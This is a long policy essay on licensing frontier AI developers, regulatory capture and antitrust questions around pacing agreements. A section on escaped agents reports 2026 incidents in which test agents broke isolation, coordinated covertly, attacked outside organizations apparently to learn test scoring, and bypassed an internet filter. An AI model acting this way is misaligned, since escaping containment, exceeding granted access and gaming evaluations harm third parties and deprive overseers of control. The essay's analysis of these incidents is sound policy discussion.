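The test results would determine what a developer could do with a finished model. If they revealed no severe risk, it could release the model without further restriction. If they left serious doubt, it might have to limit transfers of the weights and spend about a year watching for problems. If the model had both dangerous and safe uses, the developer would need to check customers' identities and limit fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. If it couldn't control a severe risk, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it. Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for the most dangerous activities, and they thought that requiring them for the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

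*Certified Safe* turns this outline into a procedure run by an imaginary Federal AI Administration. A startup planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would go through it as follows.

1. The startup reports how much computing it plans to use. A developer planning less than 10^26 FLOP would normally stop here, though the agency could call in a smaller project with an unusual design.
2. It applies for permission to train. The application describes the model and its data, gives a timetable, predicts the model's abilities at several points during training, and sets out the safeguards and the security of each data centre. A board of officials and independent experts checks it.
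3. Training begins under inspection. At each checkpoint the startup compares the partly trained model with its predictions. If the model is far ahead of them, the board can demand tighter security or halt the run.
4. Meanwhile, the agency draws up the requirements for the finished model, and the startup plans tests to show that it meets them.
5. The startup runs the tests. The agency, which has full access to the weights, repeats a sample of them. If the model fails, the startup can alter it and redo many of the tests, or ask to deploy it for a narrower purpose.
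6. The agency issues a document stating where and how the startup may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal.
7. After release, the startup retests the model, reports harmful incidents and admits inspectors. The agency can fine it, or suspend or revoke the approval.

An experienced company could base its predictions on earlier models, while a newcomer would have little evidence to base them on. If the newcomer's predictions were too low, the board might halt its training run, and if they were too high, it would pay for safeguards it didn't need.

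The scheme doesn't forbid open-weight models, but their developers would find it particularly hard to comply. They would have to test a model under the conditions in which people will use it, and since users can remove the safeguards, the model would have to be safe without them. Developers also couldn't carry out an order to withdraw a model they had released.

The scheme depends most on the list of requirements in step 4. Aviation rules are extremely specific. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody has written a list of requirements for AI that would show a model is safe if it met them all, and *Certified Safe* calls this a "deep challenge". Until someone does, a licensing board would have to rely heavily on judgement, which would make its decisions hard for newcomers to predict.

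### Calls for licensing in 2025 and 2026

Later proposals differ in what they would require permission for. In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They want to stop everyone, including the largest companies, from building machines more intelligent than people, so licensing only incumbents would not satisfy them.

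In the same month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing body in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Jayapal's proposal for company charters followed in 2026. None of these four proposals names two or three permitted companies or caps the number of licences, so they would exclude a company only if it failed to meet their conditions. Some large developers have also asked for federal rules, which makes their rivals suspicious.

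### The danger and the number of developers

The evidence that models can do serious harm is more direct for hacking, where models broke into real organizations in 2026, than for biological weapons. *Certified Safe* cites research by OpenAI, RAND and Anthropic as a sign that the next generation of models might make pathogens easier to create. But OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, found that GPT-4 gave people at most a mild advantage, and RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. Both studies tested models from 2023, so they offer little reassurance about those from 2026.

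One argument for limiting the number of developers is that each one adds risk. Suppose that each developer has a 1% chance in any year of releasing or losing a catastrophic model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 3% with three developers (1 − 0.99^3) and about 26% with thirty (1 − 0.99^30). The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a model's weights, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even if the rest think it unwise.

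However, the calculation assumes that every developer is equally dangerous. If three large developers each posed a 5% risk, because they train the most capable models and let them act most freely, their combined risk would be about 14%. Thirty small developers posing a 0.4% risk each would have a combined risk of about 11%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A regulator that cares about total risk needs to know how risky each developer is as well as how many there are.

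The number of builders also matters less once one of them publishes its model's weights. Open-weight models have lately trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which don't need an American licence to train them. An American limit might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only months, unless other countries joined in restricting the publication of weights.

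Supporters can reply that a few months are valuable because companies could use them to fix the software flaws that a new model had found. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but agrees that paying attention to the frontier lets the state see early the abilities that many more people, some of them malicious, will soon have. This is a good reason to test the newest models, but it applies regardless of how many companies build them.

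### Large laboratories and their escaped agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

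Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent bypassed an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

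OpenAI and Anthropic could afford a licence and have safety staff and years of experience, yet they lost control of their agents and were slow to notice or report it. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against any rule that treats size as a substitute for safety. They also happened before public release, so a licence that covered only deployment would have come too late to prevent them. Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that harm could occur during development.

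Supporters of licensing can draw the opposite lesson. They can argue that if a company as rich as OpenAI can't contain its agents, a startup with a tenth of the staff is unlikely to do better, and thirty such companies would have more accidents than three. Investigators could also reconstruct the July attack because they had one identifiable company to deal with. This argument is reasonable, but there are no comparable records for small developers, so the incidents can't show which group is safer. They support inspecting everyone who trains such agents more than they support limiting the number of developers.

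Aviation, the model for *Certified Safe*, gives similar reason for caution. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration over the 737 MAX, an approved airliner whose two crashes had killed 346 people. *Certified Safe* mentions the case and argues that AI companies would have more to lose by cheating, because they need approval for new models far more often than Boeing does for new aircraft. That may be true, but a regulator with only three licensed developers would find it hard to punish one, since withdrawing its licence would shut down a third of the industry.

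### Whether chips and money can enforce a limit

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their plan assumes advanced models will keep needing large resources. They wrote that if millions of people could build one, governments might do better to regulate uses and strengthen society's defences.

*Certified Safe* gives figures that put this assumption in doubt. The computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, and the computing that a dollar bought was doubling about every two years. Together, the two trends cut the cost of a given ability to a quarter each year:

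- 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 halvings a year from better methods
- 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5 halvings a year from better chips
- 2^(1.5 + 0.5) = 4

At that rate, the equivalent of a model that cost $150 million in mid-2024 would cost $1 million in early 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030, which matches the proposal's projection. H100 rental prices didn't follow the trend in 2026, but even if chip prices had not fallen since mid-2024, better methods alone would have cut the cost from $150 million to about $11 million by the end of 2026. Ball expects costs to fall faster, by about a factor of ten in a year.

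The cost of training the best models, by contrast, is rising. *Certified Safe* gives projections of $1 billion for a single training run by 2027 and perhaps $10 billion by 2032. These costs may keep small companies from building frontier models, but small companies can still obtain the abilities that frontier models had a year earlier.

If the regulator leaves its compute threshold unchanged, training runs below it will in time produce dangerous models that need no approval. Lowering the threshold to catch them will eventually mean licensing anyone with a few chips. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this problem and suggests several tiers, with light reporting for most developers and full approval for the largest projects. A tiered system would spare startups much of the burden, but it would mean giving up on preventing the spread of older dangerous abilities.

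American controls on chip exports, which began in October 2022, are the closest thing to a practical test of such limits. Ball judges that they worked reasonably well in holding back China's AI industry. Yet smugglers still moved chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek still built models close to the frontier. Within about two years, rules meant for a narrow range of products had grown into a plan to regulate large data centres and advanced models around the world. Domestic controls could rely on inspectors and court orders, and would probably be harder to evade.

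They would also have to be more selective, because the government wants domestic companies to have computing power. Some researchers propose chips that check what their owners are running. Ball objects that such a chip would contain a government-mandated security hole and might drive developers to an underground market. People can already train models on computers spread across many places, though so far only modest models. For now, a government could probably enforce a limit on the largest training runs within its own borders, but a limit on dangerous abilities would be much harder to maintain.

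### The price of concentration

Both academic proposals concede that licensing could help incumbents. Anderljung and colleagues warn that it may centralize power in the licensed companies, and that private experts who advise the regulator may bias the rules towards industry. They want governments to subsidize smaller organizations' compliance costs, consult academics and civil society, and make officials wait before taking jobs with companies they have regulated.

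They also worry that officials who can block a model could use the power for narrow political interests, and that a corrupt or authoritarian regime could do worse. This concern has become more concrete since the White House limited access to OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026. Whether or not those decisions were right, the government could reach a large part of the market by giving orders to two companies. Supporters see that reach as an advantage in an emergency, but an administration could equally use it to punish a critic.

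*Certified Safe* is less concerned about the effect on small firms. It accepts that some may be unable to afford approval, and that regulators tend to approve large, established firms' products faster and with less evidence. But it calls the problem a "shallow challenge" because few small firms will cross the compute threshold and subsidies can help those that do.

This seems to understate the burden on newcomers. A subsidy can pay for tests, but it can't easily make up for the delay, during which a rival may release a better model. The board would also decide how closely to supervise applicants based partly on their maturity and experience, so newcomers could expect more scrutiny than incumbents. The proposal's example of a new entrant is xAI, which investors valued at $24 billion in 2024. A company that wealthy can hire lawyers and wait, but a founder with less money might never apply,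 and any count of the companies excluded by the rule would then miss that founder's company.

### Nuclear secrecy

People who think governments can control dangerous knowledge often cite nuclear physics. An official reportedly did so when the two investors objected that AI was only mathematics. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could produce it. The act also made information on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using it for power "restricted data", which was secret unless the commission released it.

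This meant that nuclear information could be secret from the moment it was created, a doctrine lawyers call "born secret". Most other kinds of information become secret only when an official classifies them. Under the Act, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without a government job or contract, would already have produced restricted data.

Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own and run reactors under licence but kept the rules on restricted data. This is the closest American precedent for licensing a dangerous technology that companies also want to sell. Four manufacturers, led by Westinghouse and General Electric, later supplied nearly all the country's commercial power reactors. Licensing may have contributed to this concentration, but reactors are also enormously expensive, so the history doesn't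 show how much each factor mattered. *Certified Safe* leaves a similar question unresolved about the later decline of nuclear power, which some people blame on regulation and others on weak growth in electricity generation.

The courts came closest to testing the born-secret rule in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that he had nevertheless assembled restricted data, and Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, forbade publication. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the magazine published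 the article, and no appeals court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

The precedent offers little support for classifying AI mathematics. The government had most of the important bomb secrets from the start because its own wartime programme produced them, and scientists still published a great deal of nuclear physics. AI research, by contrast, developed in the open. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The president's ordinary power to classify covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. To make private AI research secret from birth, Congress would have to pass a law, and opponents would raise the constitutional question that the Progressive case left unanswered.

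Unpublished weights are a more plausible target, because a government could act before anyone outside the company had them. After publication, it would face the same problem it met in Madison. Secrets were also hard to protect in the early nuclear period, even at a few guarded sites. Soviet spies worked inside the American bomb programme, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, three years after the first Act.

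Chips are the AI input most like fissionable material, since they are physical objects that very few factories can make. But advanced chips, unlike bomb-grade uranium, have uses in hospitals, banks and universities. Requiring a licence for every purchase would burden thousands of organizations that will never train a frontier model, so a workable rule would have to apply only to very large clusters.

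### The cryptography controls of the 1990s

Export controls on cryptography are a closer precedent for restricting code. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and a company needed a State Department licence to export it. The rules didn't limit who could develop the technology, since Americans could build and use any cipher at home. But officials could treat posting a program on the internet as an export, so an American might need a licence to publish his own work.

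Officials judged encryption partly by the length of its key, the secret number that unlocks a message. In the early 1990s they readily allowed exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker has to try. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. Products that met the limit were now weak, and American companies complained that foreign rivals could sell better ones.

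A compute threshold can also go out of date. The limit on encryption key length left exported software too weak, whereas an unchanged compute threshold would leave increasingly capable models unregulated.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing rules in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish it. A district judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed, two to one, that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get proper court review.

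The appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government changed the rules before it did. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single technical review. Programmers could post source code publicly if they notified the government. Bernstein's victory therefore never became binding precedent, although another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

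A law that required researchers to get a licence before publishing AI mathematics or training code would probably face the same objections. It is less certain that those objections would apply to a law on publishing model weights. The 1999 panel stressed that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and it declined to say that all software is expressive. People don't read billions of weights to learn what their author thinks, so a court might see weights as closer to a machine than to an essay. A law with narrow criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal would also be more likely to survive a challenge than the encryption rules were.

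Neither case prevents the government from controlling chips, which are goods, not speech. But the Clipper chip is a warning about building controls into them. The Clinton administration promoted it in 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government recover the keys. Few customers wanted the chip, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system.

The two histories ended differently partly because the technologies did different kinds of harm. Strong encryption made spying harder, but it also protected banks and ordinary internet users, and those benefits came to outweigh the lost intelligence. A published bomb design offers no similar protection. AI models can help both attackers and defenders, so encryption may be the better comparison for a model that finds software flaws, and bomb designs for one that designs pathogens.

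### Private governance

Ball proposes to improve safety without giving a government agency control over who may build frontier models. A legislature would authorize several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers could join voluntarily, and each body would check that its members met a heightened standard of care. In return, courts could not hold a certified developer liable in tort for harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model.

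Ball argues that just as victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, people defrauded by a certified AI developer's customer could not sue the developer. The developer would still be responsible for its own failures. If a model escaped from a test at OpenAI and started defrauding strangers, for example, Ball thinks the company should probably be liable. The Hugging Face attack, a little over a year later, was a similar incident.

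He objects to a single public regulator partly because governments adopt new technology slowly, and Congress has underfunded even the bureau that enforces the popular controls on chip exports. He also expects every industry that AI threatens to lobby such a regulator. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could press it to make AI products less useful, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review the products' output. Such rules would hurt the many startups that sell services in those fields. Competing private bodies could try different standards and prices.

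The main attraction for a small developer is that joining is voluntary. It could train a model without anyone's permission and stay outside if certification cost too much, but it would then face lawsuits from which its larger rivals were protected. Developers of open-weight models would have a further difficulty, because Ball wants to encourage safeguards such as monitoring how people use a model, which he accepts these developers often can't do.

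People who hold the security argument will find the plan too weak, since the most reckless developer has little reason to join and may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. A certifier funded by its members' fees may also be lenient with them, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball foresees certifiers competing to be lenient and relies partly on government oversight to prevent it. If certifiers stayed strict, large customers and insurers might start to require a certificate, and a startup could then train a frontier model without permission but struggle to sell it without a certificate.

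## The argument that large AI companies seek rules that exclude rivals

Some of the strongest supporters of government checks on frontier models run the companies that build them. Critics suspect that these companies want rules to keep smaller rivals out. Economists had a theory of this behaviour decades before large AI models existed.

### Stigler, bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). This challenged the common view that governments regulate industries to protect the public. In Stigler's account, officials can offer an industry subsidies, fixed prices or limits on new competitors, and companies can offer donations and votes in return. He expected an established industry to prefer limits on entry to a subsidy,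 because a subsidy would attract newcomers who wanted a share of it.

Companies often win contests over regulation because they have more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings three companies $100 million between them. Each company gains about $33 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while few customers will write to Congress over a dollar. Dickinson, a law professor, takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules that lawmakers write to constrain them. But industries sometimes lose. Congress passed laws opening the airline industry to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although most American companies in both industries opposed them.

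Stigler's theory largely leaves out people who sincerely want the same rules. The economist Bruce Yandle added them in 1983 with a model he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to want the bans, which closed their legal competitors for the day.

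In a modern case, Congress gave the FDA power to regulate cigarettes in 2009, with support from both the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and Philip Morris, the market leader and maker of Marlboro. Smaller manufacturers called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". It restricted advertising, which a challenger needs more than a market leader does, and it required FDA review of new products while established brands stayed on sale. The rivals had a reasonable concern about competition, but Philip Morris's gain was no reason to think that cigarettes were safe or that the health campaigners were insincere.

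### Andreessen and Sacks make the charge

Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in a 7,000-word manifesto in June 2023 and again on a podcast the next month. He told listeners that the Baptists were people who truly feared AI and the bootleggers were big companies that wanted a cartel. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023), he added that the companies were lobbying for protection from both startups and open-source models. He found it suspicious that executives were inviting regulation, since companies usually fight it.

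Andreessen's main example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He said that bank lawyers and lobbyists had largely written it and that the same huge banks still dominated afterwards. But they had dominated before the law, so their continued dominance doesn't show that it protected them. His accusation against AI companies was also hard to check in 2023, because his firm declined to tell Confino which companies he meant.

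In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media reported. Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

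The first accusation concerns Anthropic's motive. Albergotti thought the quarrel came from a real disagreement about the technology, with Sacks expecting gradual improvement and healthy competition and Clark thinking AI systems might learn to improve themselves. If Clark believed that, he had a reason unrelated to rivals for wanting regulation.

The second accusation, about effects, was weak when Sacks made it. Newsom had signed California's SB 53, the most important state law that Anthropic had supported, only two weeks earlier, and it had not taken effect. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks may have been thinking of the many other AI bills in state legislatures, but Anthropic didn't write most of them.

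Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reports that he stressed how often the company had agreed with the Trump administration on AI policy. In the same post he pointed to the revenue exemption in SB 53 and said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The argument about customers applies to startups that build products on Anthropic's models, but not to a startup that trained a better model, which would take revenue from Anthropic.

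### What the companies asked for

Sam Altman made the request that best fits Andreessen's charge. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw a licence. He also said that new rules shouldn't burden small companies, researchers and open-source developers working below that level. Under this proposal OpenAI would need a licence first, but any company that caught up would need one too, and by then OpenAI would have years of experience with the agency.

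Altman's position changed two years later, when he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make developers get government approval before releasing models. It changed again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reproduces a reporter's notes from Congress in which Altman says he is open to mandatory testing before release, as long as lawmakers choose the right version, and that independent federal audits make sense. OpenAI published the paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* in June and called for mandatory national rules in September.

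OpenAI spent 2025 opposing the approvals it had requested in 2023, which a company with a steady plan to exclude rivals would be unlikely to do. Its changes of position look more like responses to politics than what Andreessen described. It favoured licensing when Congress was curious about AI, opposed it when the Trump administration wanted speed, and accepted mandatory rules after an embarrassing accident. Buchanan's denial that the labs had requested the Biden administration's reporting rule also counts against Andreessen's account.

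OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Most incumbents were therefore on the same side as the venture capitalists who accused them of wanting regulation, including Andreessen's firm, which also fought the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it.

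Their opposition doesn't entirely clear them of seeking to exclude rivals. The bill covered only developers that spent enormous sums on training, so it would have burdened incumbents and offered them little protection from startups. A company that wanted to exclude rivals would oppose a law like that and wait for one that did more to keep them out. But the episode does refute the claim that large AI companies welcome safety rules in general.

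Anthropic has been more consistent. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the company helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. He says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because he feared that lawmakers would write the wrong requirements into law before anyone understood the risks. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI much as aircraft are regulated. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

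This is a serious power, and Amodei wants safeguards against its use for political favouritism. But the revenue and budget thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt startups, which suggests that the framework is not meant to exclude them.

Some of Anthropic's other requests look better suited to excluding rivals. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and take stricter measures against distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one. Chinese companies make many of the cheap models that compete with Anthropic's, and Horowitz mentioned distillation when he argued that small companies could compete with large ones. Anthropic presents the measures as national security policy.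 A narrow law might affect only foreign companies that copy a model without permission, but a broad one could make distillation harder for American startups too.

### Lobbying against regulation

Large AI companies have worked hard to block regulation. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. In 2025 the company asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. It also urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had made certain federal or European safety commitments. This would have spared OpenAI duplicate paperwork but given no benefit to a startup without such commitments.

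Campaign spending is even harder to reconcile with the simple claim that large AI companies want regulation to keep out rivals. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against state AI regulation. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation wasn't official company policy, but he was funding the same campaign as Andreessen, who had accused big AI companies of wanting a government cartel. Anthropic supported the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favours AI safeguards.

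Incumbents may disagree about regulation because they benefit from different rules. A company known for caution gains if customers and governments demand caution, while a company that releases products quickly gains from fewer checks. Each is still acting out of self-interest, but their interests conflict, whereas Stigler's model treats an industry as a single buyer of regulation.

Anthropic has also lobbied privately for less strict rules than its public essays support. A draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it would also have made it very hard for the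 government to block a dangerous system. The draft suggests that Anthropic, like most companies, wanted a regulator it could accept. It is poor evidence of a plan to exclude startups, since weak federal powers over large developers don't hurt small ones.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mainly because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown that developers could lose control of a large group of agents. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a slightly more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

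His plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on the rate of progress, with an antitrust waiver so that they could discuss it. Third, the United States would seek agreement with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and going as far, in principle, as a full pause. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

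Amodei preferred a law to a voluntary pact because a law would bind companies that refused to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as wanting regulation to cover every American frontier developer. He did not call for a moratorium.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, but Musk wrote only "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither man had accepted the whole plan.

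President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responds with Stigler's argument, made half a century earlier, that an industry asks for regulation when it expects to profit from it. China's *Global Times* also accused the Americans of wanting a monopoly, but for their country rather than for particular companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper's claim that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

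### Whether the leaders need permission

Sacks, by now chair of the president's council of science advisers, answered on 13 September in a post that Townhall reproduces. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," he wrote. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, by market share, revenue growth and capability, and that they claimed to be pulling further ahead. If their unreleased models frightened them, he argued, the companies could stop improving those models that day without an antitrust waiver or a new approval process. He said that if they made regulation a condition of slowing down, he would know it was "another bid for regulatory capture".

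He was right that a company can legally slow down by itself, and some did. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. But *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, points out that both companies kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released two in November, the month it first sold shares to the public.

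Amodei's supporters would answer that if a company slows down alone, it loses customers to one that doesn't. A simple game shows the problem, using invented numbers for the value of each outcome to one company.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

A company does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A law that fined racers 2 would cut the payoffs in the bottom row to 2 and −1, and each company would then do better to slow down. So it can make sense for a company to ask the government to impose a limit that the company won't adopt alone.

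A duopoly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Two companies can watch each other more easily than ten can, and each can resume racing if the other cheats. But Sacks also told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and an agreement between competitors is what creates the antitrust problem. A presidential adviser's approval wouldn't stop customers from suing, and four customers sued five days later.

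Anthropic's conduct fits the game fairly well. Amodei proposes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. A company that feared losing its lead would accept less restraint alone than under a law that bound everyone, but so might a company that only wanted to burden its rivals.

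### The cartel charge

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors usually break it by fixing prices or dividing up customers, but agreeing to improve products more slowly can also break it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that plaintiffs could describe pacing agreements between AI companies as deals to restrict output or slow innovation.

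Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the society couldn't defend its rule by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI developers would need a better argument, or an exemption, to defend a similar agreement. Existing law partly protects registered joint research projects, which courts judge more leniently. It also allows companies to lobby the government together, even for a law that restricts competition.

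The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, but they don't claim the safety concerns are fake.

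Their evidence of an actual agreement looks thin. Musk's three words set no limit, and companies can admire one another's policies without making a deal. Lehane's admission matters more, but how much depends on what the companies had been working on. Sharing methods for detecting escaped agents would be very different from agreeing on a date for the next model.

It is also unclear how wide an exemption the companies wanted. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, though Miller, an antitrust lawyer, says these included joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Smaller technology companies, lawmakers and regulators have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's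 *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Miller is less critical but thinks developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, they could begin most of that work under existing law and seek an exemption only for the rest.

The American Conservative makes the fullest case that pacing would create a cartel. It argues that the companies lose money because each has to match the others' spending on training, so a shared limit on the pace of development would let them all spend less without fear of falling behind. It compares the plan to the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which let industries write their own codes of competition, and to railway companies that wanted published rates so they could catch cartel members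 who secretly cut prices.

The railway comparison is useful because the game above also describes a price cartel. If "slow down" becomes "charge high prices" and "race" becomes "cut prices", the numbers need not change. In both cases the companies gain from restraint, each is tempted to cheat, and inspectors help prevent cheating. But customers benefit when companies compete on price, whereas competing by cutting corners on safety may harm the public. Whether pacing is a harmful cartel therefore depends largely on how dangerous the models are.

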